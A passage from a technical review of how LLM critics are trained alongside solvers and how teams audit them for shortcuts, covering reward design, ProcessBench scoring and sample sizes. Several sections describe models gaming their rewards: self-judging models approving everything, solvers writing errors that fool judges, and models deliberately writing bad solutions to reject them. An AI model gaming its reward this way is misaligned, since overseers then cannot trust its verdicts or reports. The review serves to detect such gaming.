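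The other failure is the "Safe Bet Collapse", in which the critic gives every program a middling score. Under a reward of 1 − |v − y|, like the one for DeepSeek's critic, a score of 0.5 would always earn at least 0.5. Singh and colleagues therefore pay nothing unless the score is within 0.2 of the label:

reward = average over both programs of (1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, otherwise 0).

Without this threshold, a middling score is safe but never earns more on average than committing to the likelier verdict. A critic that is 70 percent sure a program is correct earns 0.7 on average with a score of 1, and 0.5 with a score of 0.5. The two scores earn the same average only when the critic thinks the program is equally likely to be correct or incorrect. This may be why critics settle on middling scores early in training, when committing raises the average reward only slightly and makes it much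 noisier. With the threshold, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while a score of 1 earns the same as before.

Singh and colleagues report that solution quality collapsed when they removed the threshold in a version whose critic scores one program at a time. A flaw in the critic's reward therefore damaged the solver, which supports the idea that harm spreads through the shared weights. The paper gives no figures for either failure, so it's unclear how often each occurs or how much the pairing rule contributes.

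With both remedies in place, joint training helped. Each method could write eight outputs per problem, and the joint model split its eight into four programs and four comparisons. It still solved more problems on the first attempt than a model trained only to write programs, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Fresh programs also worked better than programs the original model had written before training, as Yang and colleagues found for joint training in mathematics.

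### Critics that approve everything

In all these cases, a program supplied the labels and the critic was rewarded for matching them. Some teams have no labels and use the critic's verdict as the solver's reward. The model then gets a higher reward when it approves its own work, whether or not the work is good.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied this on instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another model turns each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The model being trained writes a response and answers the questions about it, and the response gets a higher reward when it passes more items.

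Without safeguards, the model drifted toward answering "yes" to almost everything. Its score on IFEval, an automatically graded test of instruction following, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent by step 400, while the reward it gave itself rose.

Dash and colleagues give two causes. First, the solver and the critic share blind spots, so the critic is most overconfident about the kinds of responses the solver tends to write. Second, an update can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the critic more lenient. Both changes affect the same weights, and the reward does not show which one occurred.

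Their countermeasures address both causes:

- The model answers each checklist question several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- It trains as a critic on examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses when its votes mostly agree. With eight votes, six or more "yes" votes mark an item as passed and three or fewer mark it as failed. Items in between are left out.
- If a response fails at least one item, a penalty discourages "yes" votes on all of its items.

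The next table shows the results after 100 training steps.

| Training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.89 |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes per item, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes per item, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Labelled examples and recent responses, 3 votes per item | 76.27 |
| Labelled examples and recent responses, 8 votes per item | 77.02 |

The smaller penalty may have worked better because the penalty also applies to correct approvals. If a response has the required three bullet points but uses the forbidden word "travel", the penalty discourages the correct "yes" about the bullet points.

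These gains are modest, and the runs were a quarter as long as the 400-step run that fell to 55.1 percent, so they don't show that the safeguards would hold that long. The model did much better with a separate judge, reaching 82.41 percent after 200 steps when GPT-OSS-20B answered the questions. When the judge was a frozen copy of the original model, the score after 200 steps was 73.83 percent, almost exactly where it began. Freezing the critic stops it from becoming more lenient, but this critic was so weak that the solver learned little from it.

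### Errors that convince other judges

A frozen critic can still approve a growing share of wrong answers, because the solver can learn to write errors that look right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school-level word problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the accepted answers to the rejected ones. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent.

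To separate the two effects, Zhou had the original model judge answers from before and after training. On a subset of the problems, this unchanged judge accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers from before training and 89 percent of those from after. Three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers.

When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. This fell to 1.2 percent when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing. Re-solving the problem is a shortcut elsewhere, but it worked as a remedy here because the judge could solve 93 percent of these problems. On programming problems, writing its own solution first made a small judge with 1.7 billion parameters worse, because most of its solutions were wrong.

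The drift toward approval isn't inevitable. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed it and two didn't.

### A reward for admitting errors

Shao and colleagues found that when they asked the DeepSeekMath-V2 solver to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to label the proof correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws. This happened even though the solver's training did not yet reward it for judging its own proofs.

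They responded by rewarding accurate self-assessment. The solver writes a proof and an analysis of it, and gives the proof a score s′. The separate critic gives the proof a score s and also rates the quality of the analysis. If the response has the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (quality of the analysis).

The table gives the reward when the analysis gets full marks for quality.

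| Critic's score for the proof | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The solver earns 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw and nothing for denying it, so the reward favors honesty. Repairing the flaw earns much more. The weights also discourage the solver from deliberately writing bad proofs and admitting that they are bad. Suppose a proof is either correct or fatally flawed, and an honest solver judges its own proofs accurately 75 percent of the time. The solver then earns more by trying to write correct proofs than by writing bad ones on purpose if at least 8 percent of its attempts are correct. If the weights were reversed, about 79 percent would have to be correct.

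Training rewards the solver for agreeing with the critic, which isn't quite the same as being honest. If the critic misses a gap and gives the proof full marks, a solver that admits the gap loses reward. The quality rating, a form of meta-verification, can cause the same problem by rejecting a real gap.

Shao and colleagues report that when the final model couldn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real issues in its proofs. When the model used its own scores to pick the best of 32 proofs, the critic rated its picks well above the average. But these results don't isolate the effect of the self-assessment reward, because the model had also started from a trained critic.

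### Correct verdicts and favourable verdicts

These cases suggest that a model rewarded for correct verdicts may write bad solutions that it can correctly reject, if it has influence over the solutions, while a model rewarded for favourable verdicts may approve everything.

Rewarding correct verdicts pushes the model toward writing wrong solutions and rejecting them, because it can get any problem wrong on purpose but can't get every problem right. On easy problems, it could also get its verdicts right by solving the problems correctly and accepting every solution. That would do little harm, since the solutions would be correct.

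The rule predicts the direction of a collapse but not whether one will happen. A model may also start out biased, as the DeepSeek solver was toward approving its own proofs. If such a model were rewarded for correct verdicts, this bias would at first counteract the drift toward rejection.

The two dangers also need different remedies. When a program supplies the labels, a team can balance the critic's data and reward the solver for correct solutions. When the verdict itself is the reward, nothing inside the training loop can show that the critic has become too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* describes a related case in which the model's most common answer served as the label. The reward's accuracy fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. A few outside labels can help. In one study that the review covers, labelling 20 percent of the problems prevented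 collapse when the team targeted particular problems, but not when it chose them at random.

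## Testing a trained critic for shortcuts

Every shortcut described so far can raise the reward, so a rising reward doesn't show that a critic checks solutions. A team has to test the finished critic on solutions whose faults the team already knows. The table orders seven tests roughly from least to most resource-intensive for a team that uses public step labels.

| Test | Needs | Exposes | Misses |
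|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions | Outcome labels | Verdict collapse | Re-solving, guessing from the problem, faults in the text |
| Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem | Outcome labels | Guessing from the problem | Re-solving, guessing from style |
| Deleting or changing the problem | Edited prompts | Judging by style | Re-solving, invented errors |
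| Right answers reached through a flawed step | Step labels | Re-solving | Invented errors |
| Naming the earliest error | Step labels | Invented errors, re-solving | False reasons for blaming the right step |
| Comparing the text with the verdict | A second model | Detached verdicts | Invented errors |
| Reading a sample of critiques | Experts or a meta-verifier | Invented errors, false reasons | Rare faults |

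### Tests without step labels

The easiest test is to log, throughout training, the share of correct solutions the critic accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. Both figures should come from a fixed set of solutions, because the training mix changes as the solver improves. If one falls toward zero while the other rises toward 100 percent, the critic is collapsing into giving every solution the same verdict. Good figures rule out little besides collapse, since a critic can also reach them by re-solving the problem or by guessing the verdict from the problem alone.

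To test whether a critic judges from the problem alone, a team can give it one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem and count the pairs in which both verdicts are right. Such a critic gives both solutions the same verdict and gets no pairs right, while a critic that guesses at random gets about a quarter of them right. Both would average 50 percent accuracy on individual solutions. The two solutions should come from the same solver and have similar lengths, or the critic may tell them apart by style.

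Deleting the problem statement tests whether the critic uses it. If the verdicts stay as accurate as before, the critic is judging the solution by its style or internal consistency, as some reward models largely do. Changing the problem can reveal more than deleting it. When Xu and colleagues measured how far different edits moved a reward model's scores, deleting the problem moved them least and replacing its numbers with random ones moved them most, especially on school-level problems. A team can test a critic with the same edit. If the price of a shirt in the problem is changed from 40 dollars to 60 and the solution still takes 25 percent of 40, a critic that accepts the solution hasn't compared it with the problem.

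A rough test for re-solving is to delete the steps and leave only the final answer. A critic that only compares answers should keep nearly the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues found that this edit changed the reward models' scores more than deleting the problem or half of the steps, so those models did depend on the steps. Any such edit produces input unlike the critic's training data, so a changed verdict is harder to interpret than an unchanged one.

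### ProcessBench and its F1 score

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the main public tool for the tests that need step labels. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from four sets, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH). Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or recorded that it had no errors. The critic has to give the number of that step, or −1 if there is none.

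The score used in earlier sections is the harmonic mean of e, the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names the right step, and c, the share of sound solutions for which it answers −1:

F1 = 2 × e × c ÷ (e + c).

A critic that rejects everything has c = 0, so its F1 is zero however many errors it locates. Plain accuracy would hide this failure because 2,221 of the 3,400 solutions contain an error, so the same critic gives the right verdict 65 percent of the time overall and 76 percent of the time on Omni-MATH.

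F1 doesn't show whether a critic tends to accept or reject solutions. On the MATH part, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 2.7 percent of the sound solutions and located the error in 41.9 percent of the flawed ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted 98.3 percent of the sound solutions but located the error in only 3.4 percent of the flawed ones. Their F1 scores were almost the same, at 5.1 and 6.5, so a report on a critic should also give its accuracy on flawed solutions (e) and on sound ones (c).

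A low accuracy on one class lowers the ordinary average of the two accuracies less than it lowers the harmonic mean. In *Hard2Verify*, Llama 3.3 70B scored 49.4 on the ordinary average and 2.5 on the harmonic mean, which implies an accuracy of about 98 percent on one class and 1 percent on the other.

### Right answers with a flawed step

ProcessBench also records whether each final answer is right, so a team can pick out the 521 solutions that contain a flawed step but still reach the right answer. They make up 3.5 percent of the right-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. Such solutions are common on hard problems, at least when the solvers are open models from 2024. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of 7.0 percent in a large public set of solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model.

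A re-solving critic that solved every problem in ProcessBench would accept all 521 of these solutions and still give the right verdict on 84.7 percent of the whole set. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the open model gpt-oss-120b gave the right verdict on 96.2 percent, using a majority vote over eight critiques, so it was wrong on only about 130 solutions. Even if all 130 were among the 521, the model must have rejected three quarters of the 521, so it wasn't only comparing answers.

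A critic that accepts most of these solutions may be re-solving the problems, or it may be checking steps and missing the subtle errors. To distinguish the two, the team can compare the critic's rejection rate on these solutions with its rejection rate on wrong-answer solutions to the same problems. A much higher rate on the wrong-answer solutions suggests re-solving.

### Naming the wrong step

A critic that knows a solution is wrong but invents the reason will usually blame the wrong step, so comparing its verdict-only score with its exact-step score helps reveal invented errors. On ProcessBench, Wu and colleagues report F1 scores for gpt-oss-120b of 94.2 when only the verdict counts, 86.6 when the critic may be one step off and 80.3 when it must name the exact step. They define F1 slightly differently, so these scores aren't comparable with others on ProcessBench. A critic that misses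 by one step may just disagree about where the error begins. A miss by several steps more strongly suggests an invented error, though the critic may have found a real error later in the solution.

Critics that write free text don't give a step number, so a second model has to extract one. For RefCritic, Tang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the solution and the critique, but not the problem, and asked which step the critique judged wrong. Their two critics scored 68.0 and 77.1, up from 49.7 and 68.8 before training. The training used no step labels, so rewarding verdicts and revisions can also make critics better at locating errors.

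Extraction adds its own errors. If a critic identifies the faulty step in 80 percent of flawed solutions and the extractor records that step correctly for 95 percent of those critiques, the measured share is 76 percent. The extractor can also report an error that the critic suspected but then ruled out. Checking fifty extractions by hand would show whether this matters. The method also makes scores hard to compare across papers. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 67.5 in the RefCritic tests, higher than in either of the two studies compared earlier.

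The human labels have limits too. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, adding a fourth and fifth where necessary, and discarded about 30 percent, so the solutions hardest to judge are missing. Annotators also have to decide what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained a critic to flag the first unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. Over three checkpoints of one training run, the number of flags before the labelled step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The paper suggests that the critic had become stricter than the labels, but nobody has checked these flags by hand.

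Solutions that backtrack are also hard to judge, because a step can look wrong until the solver corrects it. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave its critic the later steps as well as the earlier ones. The critic then marked the wrong step as the error in 15.7 percent of cases, down from 37.6 percent.

### Scores in 2026 and harder tests

*GPRM*'s November 2026 comparison still ranks o1-mini, a 2024 model, first on ProcessBench with 87.9. The new critics score 74.3 with four billion parameters and 75.8 with 14 billion. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists FlexiVe, a 14-billion-parameter critic, with scores from 80.4 to 90.1 on the four parts of ProcessBench. Neither comparison includes a 2026 frontier model on this benchmark.

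Wu and colleagues argue that ProcessBench is becoming too easy, because its solutions come from models that didn't reason at length and made more elementary mistakes. Several newer tests use stronger solvers or harder mathematics. For *Hard2Verify*, experts spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. At naming the first error, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests built from research mathematics. One uses papers whose authors later corrected an error, and the other uses AI-written proofs with referee reports.

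| Test | Material | A leading result |
|---|---|---|
| OPV-Bench | About 2,200 summarised solutions, school to undergraduate level | OPV-32B: 74.7 for the exact step, 83.1 for the verdict |
| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions to recent competition problems | GPT-5: 69.7 for the first error |
| VerifierBench | 888 undergraduate and doctoral proofs | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 65.1 for verdict and reasons |
| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 papers with 109 known errors | GPT-5.4 mini: about 60 percent of errors found in eight passes |
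| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 research-level proofs with 24 errors | GPT-5.5: 66 percent of errors found in one pass |

The prompt affects these results. When *Hard2Verify* asked for a label on every step and derived the first error from those labels, GPT-5 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker models got worse. A team should therefore try both prompts before concluding that its critic can't locate errors.

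Current models also differ widely on the newer tests. On VerifierBench, from Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4 percent of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9 percent of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter, accepting 78.9 percent of the valid proofs and rejecting almost twice as many invalid ones as Claude.

Outside mathematics, *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic and science and records the reason for each error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers tool-using agents and found that current models are strongly biased toward approving steps. It also warns against comparing agents by their share of correct steps, because a weak agent that gives up early makes fewer mistakes.

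### Comparing the text with the verdict

A team can find detached verdicts by deleting the verdict from each critique and asking another model which verdict the remaining text supports. That model should be given only the text, because if it also sees the solution, it may judge the solution instead. Its possible answers should include "unclear", because some critiques support neither verdict. This test takes one short model call per critique, but a critic that invents errors easily passes it, since its text does support its verdict.

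*ScalePRM* (2025) uses a broader prompt to have the second model look for four faults: missed errors, false alarms, wrong reasoning behind a right label, and a final verdict that doesn't match the analysis of the steps. An audit should count these separately, since each points to a different shortcut.

The second model should come from a different model family than the one that supplied the critic's training reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls a test that uses the same family circular, and recommends an unrelated judge, human labels held back from training, or a check that a program can run.

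### Reading a sample of critiques

Only a reader who checks each claim can tell whether a critic flags the right step for the wrong reason. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that two of their three tests count an error as identified if the critic locates it. The third test, which uses referee reports, also requires the right reason. On that test, GPT-5.5 found 54 percent of the errors when it read the proofs directly and 66 percent when it first rewrote them as separate blocks with stated premises. In both cases, roughly a quarter of the problems it reported matched nothing in the referee reports.

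An unmatched complaint may still be correct, because the corrected papers probably contain errors that their authors never mentioned. Barkallah and colleagues therefore treat their count of false errors in those papers as an upper limit. An auditor should read the unmatched complaints before calling them false.

### A worked audit

The numbers in the following audit are hypothetical. A team collects four solutions to each of 100 problems: one that is sound, one that reaches the right answer through a flawed step, and two with wrong answers and a known first error. Five critics each judge all 400 solutions. For each critic, the team also reads 100 critiques that reject a wrong answer and counts how many cite an invented error. F1 combines the share of sound solutions accepted with the share of first errors named.

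| Critic | Sound solutions accepted (of 100) | Right answers with a flawed step rejected (of 100) | Wrong answers rejected (of 200) | First errors named (of 300) | Text supports verdict (of 400) | Invented errors (in 100 critiques) | Right verdicts (percent) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 75 | 180 | 225 | 392 | 5 | 86 | 82 |
| Always rejects | 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
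| Re-solves | 90 | 10 | 196 | 30 | 398 | 3 | 74 | 18 |
| Invents errors | 90 | 75 | 180 | 90 | 396 | 60 | 86 | 45 |
| Detached verdicts | 90 | 75 | 180 | 210 | 300 | 6 | 86 | 79 |

The column for sound solutions shows which critic always rejects. That critic has a perfect record on consistency and invented errors because it writes only "This solution contains mistakes."

The re-solving critic's shortcut shows up on solutions with a right answer and a flawed step, where it rejects only 10 of 100. Without that group, it would look like the best of the five critics, because it gives the right verdict on 95 percent of the other 300 solutions, compared with 90 percent for the careful critic. Many test sets contain only the two kinds of solution that make up those 300.

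The critic that invents errors gives as many correct verdicts as the careful one in every group. It differs in the column for first errors, where it names 90 of 300, and in the sample that people read. The critic with detached verdicts has a respectable F1 of 79, and only the comparison of text and verdict shows that a quarter of its verdicts don't follow from what it wrote.

A critic that guesses from the problem alone isn't in the table, but the design would catch it too. All three groups come from the same 100 problems, so this critic would accept the same share of each group.

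### How many critiques to read

Suppose a team wants to know whether a critic invents errors in 5 percent of its critiques or in 15 percent. If the team reads 100 critiques and fails the critic when ten or more contain invented errors, it will wrongly fail a 5 percent critic about 3 percent of the time and wrongly pass a 15 percent critic about 6 percent of the time. With 30 critiques, the best cut-off is three, and the team will wrongly fail the 5 percent critic about 19 percent of the time and wrongly pass the 15 percent critic about 15 percent of the time. The hand check in the Mirror-Critique project used samples of 30.

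Comparing two critics takes more reading, because both rates are uncertain. A team needs about 140 critiques from each critic to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5 and 15 percent at the usual significance level. These should be critiques of different solutions, since critiques of the same solution tend to repeat the same mistake.

A meta-verifier can read thousands of critiques, but its own mistakes distort the measured rate of invented errors. If it catches 90 percent of critiques with invented errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones, a true rate of 5 percent would be measured as 14 percent, and a true rate of 15 percent as 22 percent. Correcting for this requires knowing the meta-verifier's error rates, which again requires critiques that people have labelled. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used 49 such critiques to compare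 automatic judges. With a sample that small, a measured accuracy of 80 percent could be off by about 11 points in either direction.

If a team reads 100 critiques and finds no invented errors, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. The result also applies only to solutions like those in the sample. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* reports that flawed proofs misled standard models when the proofs presented false claims from an unfamiliar field in a rigorous-looking form. A critic that passes this test on competition problems could fail in the same way on research mathematics.

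After the audit, a solver trained on the critic's verdicts may learn to write errors that the critic misses, as happened in Zhou's experiment with word problems. A team that uses its critic as a reward therefore needs to repeat the audit on fresh solutions while the solver trains.
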